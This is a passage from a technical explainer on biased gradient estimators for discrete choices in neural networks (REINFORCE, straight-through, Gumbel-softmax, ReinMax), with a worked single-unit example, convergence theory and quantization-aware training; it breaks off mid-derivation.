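# Biased gradient estimators for discrete choices, and what they do to the solutions networks learn

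## Why discrete choices have no usable gradient, and four ways to estimate one

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The standard method, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss for every parameter (how much the loss would change if that parameter rose a little), then moves each one a small step downhill. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Backpropagation, the algorithm nearly all deep learning uses to compute the gradient, starts at the loss and works backwards, multiplying together the slopes of the steps along the way.

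A discrete choice is a step whose output jumps between separate values, which leaves it without a usable gradient. Engineers introduce one when they save memory by rounding each weight (a parameter that scales one unit's influence on another) to one of a few permitted levels. A mixture-of-experts model makes one when it sends each token, a word or a piece of one, to only a few of its many expert subnetworks. Sparse codes also involve discrete choices, because each unit is active for a few inputs and outputs exactly zero for the rest.

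Rounding to the nearest tenth turns a weight of 0.537 into 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.538 still gives 0.5, so the loss doesn't change and the slope is zero. The output stays at 0.5 until the weight reaches 0.55, where it jumps to 0.6 and the slope is undefined. An on/off unit behaves the same way around its threshold, and so does choosing the expert with the highest score. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) points out that the derivative of that choice is zero except where the winner changes, and there it is undefined. Because backpropagation multiplies slopes, a single zero makes the gradient zero for everything before the choice.

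Researchers therefore train such networks with a gradient estimator, a rule for computing an approximate gradient when the exact one is zero, undefined or takes too much computation. Most of these estimators are systematically wrong, but they work well enough that few people worry. Anyone who examines a trained network to understand how it works or judge whether it is safe still has reason to ask whether the estimator influenced what the network learned.

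### The average has a slope where no single case does

The loss is flat for one input and one outcome of the choice, but the expected loss, averaged over the data and any random choices the network makes, usually isn't.

Suppose first that the network chooses at random among n options. It computes a score for each option, collected in θ, and turns the scores into probabilities π₁, …, πₙ with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Write fᵢ for the loss that follows if the network takes option i. Then

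L(θ) = Σᵢ πᵢ fᵢ  and  ∇L = Σᵢ fᵢ ∇πᵢ.

The expected loss changes smoothly with the scores because the probabilities do. For an on/off unit that is on with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the score a is p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₀), where f₁ is the loss with the unit on and f₀ is the loss with it off.

The formula takes a lot of computation because it needs the loss for every option, which means running the rest of the network n times. If there are several choices, the rest of the network must run once for every combination. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that K options at each of L places give K to the power L combinations. Even a small network that makes twenty choices, each among ten options, has 10²⁰ combinations.

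A network with a fixed threshold makes no random choices, but its inputs vary, and this is enough. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, every value equally likely. The loss is a if x exceeds a threshold θ, and b otherwise. Since x exceeds θ with probability 1 − θ, the expected loss is

L(θ) = a(1 − θ) + bθ,

and its slope is b − a. Yet every single input gives a slope of zero, because a and b are constants and a tiny move of θ leaves almost any given x on the side where it was. The slope comes entirely from inputs that change sides. Raise θ by 0.01 and one input in a hundred tips over from a to b; with a = 1 and b = 3, the expected loss goes up by 0.02.

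In a real network, the losses on the two sides also depend on the parameters, and inputs may be dense or rare near the threshold. The slope then has two parts. One is the average of the ordinary slopes on either side, which backpropagation computes. The other, the boundary term, is the density of inputs at the threshold times the jump in loss there, b − a. Backpropagation omits this term, and more data does not help, because the average loss over a thousand training examples is a staircase of a thousand small steps, still flat between steps. Gourevitch and colleagues describe the same failure for random choices. The average of the samples' derivatives is zero even though the derivative of the average is not, because averaging and differentiation can't be swapped as usual when the samples jump.

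Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a hard threshold with noise added to its input is equivalent to a unit that switches on at random. The probability that the unit switches on rises smoothly with the input.

### Bias, variance and the objective they refer to

A gradient estimator gives different estimates each time it is run with the same parameters, because each run samples different choices or different data. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter, and the bias is the difference between their average and the true gradient. The scatter averages out over many small steps, though taking small steps slows training. Bias shifts the estimates in the same direction every time, so it can change which solution training converges to.

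"True gradient" usually means the gradient of the expected loss of the network with its hard choices in place, and it has that meaning here unless another objective is named. The objective matters because the same computation can be biased for one objective and unbiased for another. For example, Maddison and colleagues replace a hard choice with a smooth blend of the options during training. Their gradients are unbiased for the blended network but biased for the network with the hard choice, which is the one they evaluate at test time.

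Gourevitch and colleagues raise a subtler version of the problem in a remark. The true gradient depends only on the loss at the discrete values themselves. Many estimators also use the slope of the loss at those values, which depends on how the formula continues between them, even though the network never outputs anything in between. For a unit whose output h is either 0 or 1, the losses h and h² are always equal. But h has slope 1 at both values, whereas h² has slope 0 at h = 0 and slope 2 at h = 1, so an estimator that uses slopes will treat two identical problems differently. Gourevitch and colleagues handle this by counting the formula in between as part of the problem's specification. That is reasonable, but it means an arbitrary detail of how someone wrote the code can affect the estimated gradient.

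### The score-function estimator

The oldest of the four estimators avoids the slope of the loss altogether. Since ∇πᵢ = πᵢ ∇log πᵢ, the exact gradient is an average of fᵢ ∇log πᵢ over options weighted by their own probabilities, and sampling can estimate an average of that kind. Draw an option D, run the rest of the network once, and compute

(f_D − b) ∇log π_D,

where b is a baseline, a constant close to the typical loss. If the sampled option did better than the baseline, the update makes it more likely next time; if it did worse, less likely. For the on/off unit the formula is (h − p)(f − b). Williams introduced the general rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, writing it in terms of reward instead of loss. He proved that it is unbiased for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output.

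The baseline does not change the estimator's average, but it can greatly reduce its variance. Suppose p = 0.5 and the loss is 100 with the unit on and 101 with it off. The exact gradient is 0.25 × (100 − 101) = −0.25. Without a baseline, the estimator gives 50 half the time and −50.5 the other half. These average to the exact gradient, but each is about 200 times too large in magnitude. With a baseline of b = 100.5, both outcomes give exactly −0.25. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, derived the best constant baseline for this type of unit. It is an average of the loss weighted by (h − p)², which equals 100.5 in this example.

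Subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't reduce the variance enough in a network with hundreds of such units. Each unit's estimate uses the same overall loss, and other units cause most of the variation in that loss. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) states that the variance grows linearly with the number of dimensions sampled. Bengio and colleagues had to train their on/off units with a learning rate (the size of the downhill step) a hundred times smaller than the rest of the network's. However, the estimator works even when the loss is a black box with no slope. Reinforcement learning of language models builds on it for this reason, commonly adding a clipping step that reintroduces some bias.

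### The straight-through estimator

Here the idea is to keep the hard choice in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, and to pretend in the backward pass that the choice was the identity function, with slope 1. For a rounded weight, the slope of the loss with respect to the rounded value goes unchanged to the underlying weight, the full-precision number behind it. For a random choice, the slope with respect to the sampled option D goes on to the probabilities:

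∇f(D) · dπ/dθ.

This can be written in one line of code as π + stopgrad(D − π), where "stopgrad" marks a quantity that backpropagation should treat as a constant. The forward value is D, since the two copies of π cancel, and the gradient is that of π. The estimator needs one forward and one backward pass, and its variance is low.

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the estimator to the perceptron, the trainable threshold unit of the late 1950s. Its modern form comes from *Using noise as a regularizer*, a lecture in Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 online course. Hinton makes the hidden units random and binary on the forward pass, then backpropagates as if they had output their probabilities. He says that this "isn't exactly correct", but is close to correct if each unit contributes little to any unit in the layer above. The course slides, *Neural Networks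 for Machine Learning* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues), recommend binary random units for learning 30-bit codes of documents. Bengio and colleagues named the estimator in 2013. They tried it with and without the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), and got better results without it, so two versions have been in use from the start.

For a decade the method had no real theory. Liu and colleagues supplied one for random choices among any number of options, and the argument is short. The probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and subtracting the average loss from every fᵢ changes nothing. The exact gradient is therefore

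∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ) ∇πᵢ.

Every term in the double sum contains a difference in loss between two options, fᵢ − fⱼ. Averaged over its samples, the straight-through estimator replaces this difference with ∇f(eⱼ) · (eᵢ − eⱼ), where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the slope of the loss at option j to extrapolate in a straight line to option i.

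With an on/off unit one can see at a glance what goes missing. Leaving out the common factor p(1 − p), the exact gradient is f(1) − f(0), while the straight-through average is

p f′(1) + (1 − p) f′(0).

The straight-through estimate is unbiased if the loss is a straight line between 0 and 1, but curvature causes bias. For the loss h², the exact difference is 1 and the straight-through average is 2p, so the estimate is too small for a unit that is mostly off and too large for one that is mostly on. Bengio and colleagues called the method "clearly a biased estimator" but thought that it at least has the right sign for a single layer, which is not true for every loss. If the loss dips between 0 and 1, the slope at the sampled value can have the opposite sign to the true difference, and training can then settle on the wrong answer even for a single binary choice.

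The straight-through estimator's errors compound across layers. Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025), in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, list conditions under which it stays unbiased through many layers. Every unit's probability of switching on must be a linear function of the units below it, and the loss must be linear in the outputs. No useful deep network meets these conditions exactly. The paper also considers a family of related rules that weight the two end slopes differently. Under some assumptions about the loss and the units' average input, the straight-through weights, p and 1 − p, fall in the range that keeps both bias and variance low. This may partly explain why the estimator is still used despite having little theoretical justification.

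### The pseudo-derivative

People who train networks of fixed thresholds often prefer a local version of the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the step function H(h), which is 1 if the unit's input h exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The backward pass replaces the step's derivative with a made-up one, S′(h), also called a surrogate gradient. S′(h) is usually a bump that is highest at the threshold and fades on either side, such as the slope of a sigmoid. Most of the gradient therefore goes to units near their thresholds, and units far from them get almost none. This makes intuitive sense because a small change in input can flip only a unit near its threshold. If S′(h) is 1 everywhere, the method reduces to the plain straight-through estimator.

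The method is used mainly in binary networks, whose units output 0 or 1, and in spiking networks, whose units accumulate input over time, leak some of it, and fire when the total crosses a threshold. It takes no more computation than ordinary backpropagation, but users have to choose the height, width and shape of the bump, and for a long time they could do this only by trial and error. Walker and colleagues mention that practitioners scale the bump down by a factor of about 0.3 to keep training stable.

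The same paper interprets the bump as noise. Suppose each unit fires at random with probability F(h), a smooth curve, and this noisy network is trained with the straight-through estimator. Its backward pass is the same as that of the network with fixed thresholds and a pseudo-derivative S′, provided that S′ equals F′. Choosing a bump is therefore in effect choosing an amount of noise, with a wider bump meaning more noise, and then estimating the gradient of a noisy network that is never run. Whether a pseudo-derivative is biased therefore depends on whether the target is the gradient of the noisy network or that of the expected loss of the network with hard thresholds. Sparse autoencoders with learned thresholds target the expected loss with hard thresholds, using a narrow bump as a kernel to estimate the boundary term from inputs near the threshold.

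### Gumbel-softmax and its straight-through form

The last estimator begins with an exact way to make a random choice among options. Draw a number u between 0 and 1 for each option, compute gᵢ = −log(−log u), and pick the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. The gᵢ follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and with this particular noise each option wins with exactly its probability πᵢ. All the randomness now sits in the gᵢ, which do not depend on the parameters. The only obstacle left is picking the largest, and a softmax can soften that:

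yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the result is to a hard choice. Take probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, which makes the second option the hard choice. At τ = 0.1 the formula gives weights of about 0.002, 0.998 and 0.000, which is almost a hard choice. At τ = 1 they are 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03, and at τ = 10 they are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28, nearly an even mixture. Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues published this construction independently in November 2016. Maddison and colleagues called it the "Concrete distribution".

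In the plain form, the rest of the network receives the blend y, which is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation works. Lowering the temperature τ brings the blended objective closer to the discrete one and so reduces the bias, but it also makes the gradients erratic. They are near zero most of the time and enormous when two options almost tie. The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues decayed τ exponentially to a minimum of 0.5.

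Some networks cannot use a blend of options. In *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, Vilar and Saiz (2026) simulate chemistry molecule by molecule, and each step must pick one reaction because 0.6 of a reaction has no physical meaning. They use straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which Jang and colleagues had also proposed. Its forward pass uses only the winning option, and its backward pass uses the gradient of the soft version, y. Vilar and Saiz used it to train a simulated gene network with 203,796 parameters to recognise 98.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. For the first 16 of 80 rounds of training, they had to use the soft version in the forward pass too, because the winning option alone gave too little signal to start from.

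Walker and colleagues' analysis shows that straight-through Gumbel-softmax is biased at every temperature. Vilar and Saiz therefore slightly overstate their case when they describe their estimates as effectively unbiased at low temperature, with variance as the remaining problem and large batches of simulations as the solution. For an on/off unit, the average estimate approaches the mean of the slopes at the two ends, ½f′(1) + ½f′(0), as the temperature τ goes to zero. This is correct for any loss that is linear or quadratic between off and on, but generally wrong for others, and larger batches don't reduce the bias. Vilar and Saiz argue more convincingly that optimisation needs only a useful direction of descent, not an unbiased gradient. That is a fair explanation of why the loss goes down, but it doesn't establish which of the many low-loss solutions the direction leads to.

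### Refinements, and what each one buys

Later estimators mostly recombine these parts. *REBAR* (2017) starts from the score-function estimator and subtracts a correlated estimate computed on the Gumbel-softmax blend, which cancels most of the noise. It then adds back a low-variance estimate of what it subtracted, which keeps the result unbiased. ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues propose in the same paper as their Taylor analysis, aims to reduce bias. It averages the slopes at both ends instead of using only one, which makes it exact for quadratic losses, and it still needs only one backward pass.

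ReinMax reduces bias but increases variance. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on the same partly trained network. They reduce ReinMax's variance with Rao-Blackwellization, which means averaging over randomness that does not affect the outcome. Many different draws of Gumbel noise lead to the same winner, so one can hold the winner fixed and average the gradient over the draws. The earlier Gumbel-Rao estimator does this for straight-through Gumbel-softmax. It has less variance and, in theory, the same expectation, but takes roughly three times as long to run. Wang and Bui found that the public implementations of Gumbel-Rao leave out one of the derivatives in the formula, so an estimator's bias as implemented can differ from the bias in its derivation. They kept the omission because it works well in practice,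 and they report that it adds bias to one of their own estimators.

### Telling the estimator's effects from everything else

None of this shows which estimator to use, and the estimators' ranking also varies between experiments. Jang and colleagues trained the same small networks on MNIST with several estimators, choosing the best learning rate for each. One task was to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half. The other was to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and learns to generate images from codes. The figures are test losses in nats, a unit of information, and lower is better.

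| Task and type of choice | Score function | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, on/off units | 72.0 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Completion, ten options | 73.1 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Autoencoder, on/off units | 112.2 | 116.0 | 105.0 | 111.5 |
| Autoencoder, ten options | 110.6 | 110.9 | 101.5 | 107.8 |

The score-function estimator, the only unbiased one in the table, does much worse than the others on completion, but it beats straight-through by almost four nats on the autoencoder with on/off units. Bengio and colleagues had also found that a biased estimator can train a better network than an unbiased but noisy one. In their comparison, 2,000 on/off gates, each open a tenth of the time, controlled a hidden layer. The network misclassified 1.39% of test digits when trained with straight-through gradients and 1.89% with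 the score-function estimator.

Comparisons like these come close to what we need to tell whether an estimator has shaped a result. A matched comparison changes only the gradient estimator and keeps architecture, loss and data fixed. The straight-through and score-function columns are matched, since both networks make the same hard choices in the forward pass. The plain Gumbel-softmax column is not quite matched to them, because that network trains on blends, so its training loss also differs. Hinton's lecture has a similar problem. His network with random binary units trained more slowly than the ordinary one and did significantly better on the test set, but he had changed the forward pass as well as the backward pass, so the noise alone could explain the gain.

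*Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) provides a cleaner example, using models of hardware whose units fire at random. When the hidden layer used the identity version of straight-through, test accuracy levelled off below about 93%, whichever estimator the output layer used. Accuracy passed 98% when the hidden layer used a different estimator and the output layer kept straight-through. The five-point difference came from the gradient rule used in the backward pass, though it could have been mistaken for a limit of the hardware.

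Researchers routinely measure accuracy, but two networks with the same accuracy can still differ in which units they use, which expert handles which tokens, or where their thresholds lie. Interpretability researchers treat these properties as facts about the model, though any of them may come from the data, the loss, the architecture or the gradient estimator. Examining a single trained network can't separate these causes, because all four shaped it. Retraining with a different estimator and everything else fixed can reveal the estimator's effect, as long as the resulting difference is larger than the one between two runs that differ only in their random seed. For each kind of network that learns through discrete choices, the question is whether anyone has made that comparison and what changed when they did.

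## A single yes-or-no choice worked through with each estimator

The smallest problem on which these estimators disagree has one parameter, θ. A unit outputs z, which is 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and 0 otherwise. The loss is (z − t)², with the target t fixed at 0.45. *REBAR* used this problem to show how a biased estimator can go wrong, and later papers on gradient estimation kept it as a benchmark. The unit can't output 0.45. It can output 1, for a loss of 0.55² = 0.3025, or 0, for a loss of 0.45² = 0.2025. Off is better, so the best policy is p = 0, and the expected loss

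L = 0.3025p + 0.2025(1 − p) = 0.2025 + 0.1p

falls steadily all the way there.

### The term that straight-through leaves out

The same expected loss can be written as

L = (p − t)² + p(1 − p).

Here (p − t)² is the loss the unit would have if it output p instead of a 0 or a 1, and it is smallest at p = 0.45. The other term, p(1 − p), is the variance of z. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero only at p = 0 and p = 1, so only this term pushes the unit to commit to one option.

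The straight-through estimator drops the variance term. It uses the slope of the loss at the sampled value, 2(z − t), which averages to 2(p − t), the slope of (p − t)². Training therefore settles at p = 0.45, where the expected loss is 0.2475. Starting from p = 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.2525, this is a tenth of the possible improvement.

At p = 0.45, the unit is on 45% of the time, when the slope of 1.1 lowers p, and off 55% of the time, when the slope of −0.9 raises it. The two effects cancel on average, because 0.45 × 1.1 = 0.55 × 0.9. Below 0.45, the average estimate has the wrong sign, which Bengio and colleagues thought couldn't happen with a single layer.

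The bias doesn't always favour hedging. If the sign of the loss is flipped to −(z − 0.45)², the best policy is p = 1, but straight-through pushes p away from 0.45 in both directions. A unit that starts at p = 0.5 correctly ends up on, but one that starts at p = 0.4 ends up permanently off.

### Where each estimator starts and where it stops

The table gives the average estimate at θ = 0 (p = 0.5), the standard deviation of a single estimate there, the value p converges to in training, and the expected loss of the hard choice at that value. The straight-through estimates include the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p). Leaving it out would multiply them by four at θ = 0 without changing where p converges.

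| Estimator | Average at θ = 0 | Standard deviation | Resting p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Score function, no baseline | 0.025 | 0.126 | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Straight-through | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.2475 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.017 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.240 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.017 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.246 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.226 |
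| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.2025 |

At the start, where p = 0.5, the straight-through estimator is unbiased for any quadratic loss because it gives equal weight to the loss's slopes at the two ends. The bias appears only as p moves away from 0.5, so someone who measured it at initialisation would find none.

Straight-through is also noisier than the score-function estimator here. The score-function estimator is usually noisier because other units add noise to the loss, but this example has no other units.

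For the Gumbel-softmax rows, the blend of the two options is y = sigmoid((θ + g)/τ), where g is the difference between two Gumbel draws. At θ = 0 and τ = 1, y is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average gradient is the average of 2(y − 0.45)y(1 − y), which is 2(1/12 − 0.45/6) = 1/60, or about 0.017. Training lowers the loss of the blend, (y − t)², and a blend can get close to 0.45 where a hard choice of 0 or 1 can't. *REBAR* reports the same outcome, with the Gumbel-softmax run settling on a random policy while every unbiased estimator reached the right answer.

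This does not show up in the training loss. At τ = 1, the blended network settles at a loss of about 0.08, a third of the 0.24 that the hard choice would give. Gourevitch and colleagues found a similar gap in a variational autoencoder with 24 on/off units. When they trained it through their own softened sampler with deliberately coarse settings, the best training loss was 87.3. When they drew discrete samples, the best loss was 174.5. More careful settings closed nearly all of the gap.

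### Lower temperature, less bias, more noise

*REBAR* notes that lowering the temperature fixes this problem, and for a single unit we can calculate how low it must be. As p approaches 0, the average Gumbel-softmax gradient keeps the right sign only if τ is below 1 − 2t, which is 0.1 here. Training takes p to 0 if τ is at or below this threshold, but stops at some intermediate p if τ is higher.

The threshold of 0.1 is also the difference in loss between the two options, so the smaller that difference, the lower the temperature must be. With t = 0.49 the temperature must be 0.02 or less. The standard deviation of a single estimate is then about 0.65 at θ = 0, roughly 130 times the exact gradient of 0.005. With t = 0.45 and τ = 0.1, the standard deviation is only about 12 times the exact gradient. No single temperature therefore suits every choice in a network that makes many choices, some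 of them close.

The straight-through form still has its own bias. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, bounds this bias by the mismatch between the hard value in the forward pass and the soft value in the backward pass. It also finds that the bias can persist even when the network gives one option a probability close to 1.

### When the bias vanishes and when it grows

Straight-through is unbiased when the loss is linear, so changing the loss formula between 0 and 1 can remove the bias without changing the discrete problem. Gourevitch and colleagues showed this on a version of the benchmark with 128 independent units. With the usual formula, straight-through stalled early. When they replaced the formula with a straight line through the same two values, which for one unit is 0.2025 + 0.1z, straight-through gave the exact gradient on average, with little noise, and beat every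 other estimator they tried. They conclude that the benchmark is a weak basis for ranking estimators. They also point out that its units don't interact, so two evaluations of the loss are enough to recover the whole gradient.

The benchmark still shows how curvature affects the estimators. With a cube, |z − 0.45|³, in place of the square, straight-through settles at p = 0.40. With an exponent of 1.5, it settles at 0.47. The best policy is p = 0 in all three cases, so where straight-through settles depends on the curve between the two options, not on the options themselves. ReinMax's estimate is exact for the square. For the other two exponents, it has the wrong size but the right sign, so ReinMax still reaches p = 0.

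Correcting for curvature in this way can still leave the gradient with the wrong sign. *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023) observes that with a nonlinear objective, straight-through can have the wrong sign everywhere and converge to the worst policy. For example, the loss 6z² − 4z³ − z is 0 at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1, but its slope is −1 at both points, so straight-through and ReinMax both drive the unit to p = 1.

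Interaction between units adds another way to fail. Suppose two units have to divide a job so that exactly one of them is on, with loss (z₁ + z₂ − 1)². The expected loss is

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂),

and straight-through again follows only the squared term. That term is zero whenever p₁ + p₂ = 1, so training can stop at 0.6 and 0.4, where the units still fail 48% of the time. The exact gradient would push the likelier unit fully on and the other off.

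However, interaction between units does not by itself bias the estimate. If the loss is z₁z₂, the slope for unit 1 is z₂, which averages to p₂, the correct gradient. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) gives the general rule for independent units. Any loss on on/off values can be written as a polynomial in which no variable appears squared, and the derivative of that polynomial is an unbiased estimate. Straight-through instead differentiates the neural network, which computes a different function that matches the polynomial only when every unit is fully on or off, so its estimate can be biased.

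Having many layers adds a second source of error. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the straight-through estimator for networks with many layers. The derivation uses a linear approximation of the loss around the sampled output. At every layer, it also uses a linear approximation of the function that turns each unit's input into its probability of switching on.

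An estimator that softens each choice can accumulate error over a long chain of choices, even when the loss is linear. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, simulate a random walk that steps up with probability p and down otherwise. After n steps, the expected position has slope 2n with respect to p. Gumbel-softmax gradients at temperature 1 moved further from this slope with every step, while at temperature 0.1 they stayed close on average but varied widely from run to run. With p = 0.4, as in their plot, each step at temperature 1 contributes only about 68% of its true slope, so after 50 steps the estimate is near 68 instead of 100. Plain straight-through would be exact on this walk. For realistic simulations, Quera-Bofarull and colleagues expect it to do well when many similar individuals average out, and badly when single random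 events can change the course of the simulation.

### What biased gradient descent guarantees

Optimisation theory has general results about gradient descent with a biased gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, assume that at every point

‖bias‖² ≤ m‖∇L‖² + ζ²,

where m measures the part of the bias that shrinks along with the true gradient and ζ² the part that doesn't. If ζ = 0 and m is below 1, the average estimate always points partly downhill. Training then reaches a point where the true gradient is zero, just as unbiased training would, only more slowly. If ζ is above 0, they can guarantee only that the squared gradient falls to around ζ²/(1 − m), and they construct a case in which it gets no lower.

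In the worked example, this guarantee holds only for p between 0.45 and 0.55. Without the common factor p(1 − p), the exact gradient is 0.1 and the bias of straight-through is 2p − 1, which is smaller in size than the gradient only in that range. A unit that starts at 0.5 makes progress until p reaches 0.45, where the bias cancels the gradient.

More training doesn't remove the error caused by bias. For losses that satisfy a further condition linking the size of the gradient to the distance from the best loss, Ajalloeian and Stich bound the remaining error by a sum of three parts. The first comes from the starting point and shrinks with every step. The second comes from noise and shrinks with smaller steps. The third comes from ζ and isn't affected by taking more steps or smaller ones. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) works through an exact case with a quadratic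 loss, in which the influence of the starting point fades and the average position converges to a point other than the minimum. Smaller steps can even make a biased result look more trustworthy. In a one-parameter simulation in *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019), a slight bias moved the point of convergence considerably, and smaller steps made the runs cluster more tightly around the biased answer.

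According to *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), optimisers that adapt the step size for each parameter do not remove a constant bias. But if the bias shrinks quickly enough during training, they can converge as fast as they would with no bias. This gives some support to the habit of lowering the Gumbel-softmax temperature during training.

"Convergence to a neighbourhood" often means only that training reaches a region where gradients are small, and the solutions there can be poor. At p = 0.45 the true gradient with respect to θ is only 0.025, yet the best policy is infinitely far away in θ, since p reaches 0 only as θ goes to minus infinity. Ajalloeian and Stich give a more extreme example, a simple convex loss on which a bounded bias makes training diverge at any step size.

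### From one unit to a network

Something like this single-unit failure also occurs in variational autoencoders, even though a network has many parameters and its later layers can adapt to whatever the earlier ones do. Gourevitch and colleagues' model with 24 on/off units reached a loss of 108.1 with straight-through and 95.5 with ReinMax. With 48 units, the losses were 99.2 and 87.7. ReinMax is the noisier of the two, so variance can't explain its advantage. Wang and Bui tried a variant of ReinMax with almost as little noise as straight-through but much more bias than ReinMax, and report that it does not work in practice.

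On ListOps, a test of nested arithmetic on lists, Liu and colleagues got 66.3% accuracy with straight-through and 68.1% with ReinMax, a small difference given that the spread between ReinMax runs was 1.2 points. They also found that GST-1.0, a variant of straight-through, did well on autoencoders and badly on the 0.45 problem. After discussion with its inventors, they attribute this to "an implicit prior" in favour of policies that don't commit to one option, a preference that isn't part of the loss.

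For larger models the evidence is less direct. In *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, Yang and Aamodt (2025) train networks with rounded weights, including language models of up to 0.3 billion parameters. They argue that straight-through works too well not to be mostly accurate, but that it occasionally points the wrong way. When they corrected it using measured changes in the loss, the accuracy of small image classifiers rose by 1 to 8% for the same number of training steps, though each step needed two extra forward passes. The correction changes the noise as well as the bias, so the gain can't be attributed to the change in bias alone.

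## Quantized networks trained with straight-through gradients

Quantization means rounding a network's weights, and often its activations (the outputs of its units), to a few permitted levels. Two bits allow four levels, three allow eight and four allow sixteen. The simplest method is to train an ordinary network and round its weights afterwards. This loses almost no accuracy at eight bits but often ruins the network at four or fewer. Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, fine-tuned ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 88.5% at full precision, 35.6% after rounding to four bits and 10.3% after rounding to three, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When they also rounded the weights during training, so that the network could adapt, the three-bit version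 reached 85.7%.

### How quantization-aware training works

Engineers call this second method quantization-aware training. For every weight, the training program stores the full-precision underlying weight w. The network itself uses the rounded weight

q(w) = s · round(w/s),

where s is the distance between levels. Values beyond the last level go to the last level.

In each training step, the program rounds all the weights, runs the network with the rounded weights and measures the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each rounded weight. The straight-through estimator then uses that gradient to update the underlying unrounded weight, as if there had been no rounding. Most versions set the gradient to zero for weights that are already above the highest quantization level or below the lowest.

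Suppose the levels are a tenth apart and the underlying weight is 0.537, which rounds to 0.5. If the slope of the loss there is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step lowers the underlying weight to 0.517. This still rounds to 0.5, so the network does not change. If the slope stays the same, the fifth step takes the underlying weight to 0.437, and the rounded weight drops to 0.4. The underlying weight accumulates small updates, which change the network only when they add up to enough to move the rounded weight to a new level. After training, the engineer keeps the rounded weights and discards the underlying ones.

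Yang and Aamodt trained their small language models with straight-through gradients, but a low-bit language model can also be made by rounding a trained model one layer at a time. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, count this among the most widely adopted methods for large models. An analyst needs to know which method produced a model before attributing any of its properties to straight-through gradients.

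### A rounded weight has no true gradient to compare with

When a threshold acts on something that varies with the input, averaging over the data gives the expected loss a slope. But a weight of 0.537 rounds to 0.5 for every training example, so the expected loss is as flat between thresholds as the loss on one example.

Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022), object to the common complaint that the straight-through estimator is biased in this setting. The forward pass uses only the quantized weights, so it is unclear what a correct gradient for the underlying weights would be. One can still be defined by changing the forward pass to round each weight up or down at random, with a probability that depends on its underlying value. The expected loss then has a gradient with respect to the underlying weights, and the score-function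 estimator is unbiased for it. A more practical test is to check whether another combination of levels would have given a lower loss than the one training ended with.

### Why the choice of pseudo-derivative hardly matters for weights

Researchers have proposed many pseudo-derivatives for rounding, most of them meant to follow its staircase shape more closely than straight-through's constant slope of 1 does. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen examples and proves that a large class of these pseudo-derivatives trains a network almost the same way as straight-through. This is the strongest result against the view that the choice of estimator greatly affects quantized networks.

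The proof starts from a simple observation about bins. A bin is the interval of underlying values that round to the same level. While a weight stays inside its bin, nothing else in the network depends on where in the bin it is. A pseudo-derivative S′(w) only changes how fast the weight crosses: quickly where S′ is large and slowly where it is small. If we stretch the slow parts of the bin and shrink the fast parts, the weight moves at a constant speed, which is how it would move under straight-through. The map that does this is

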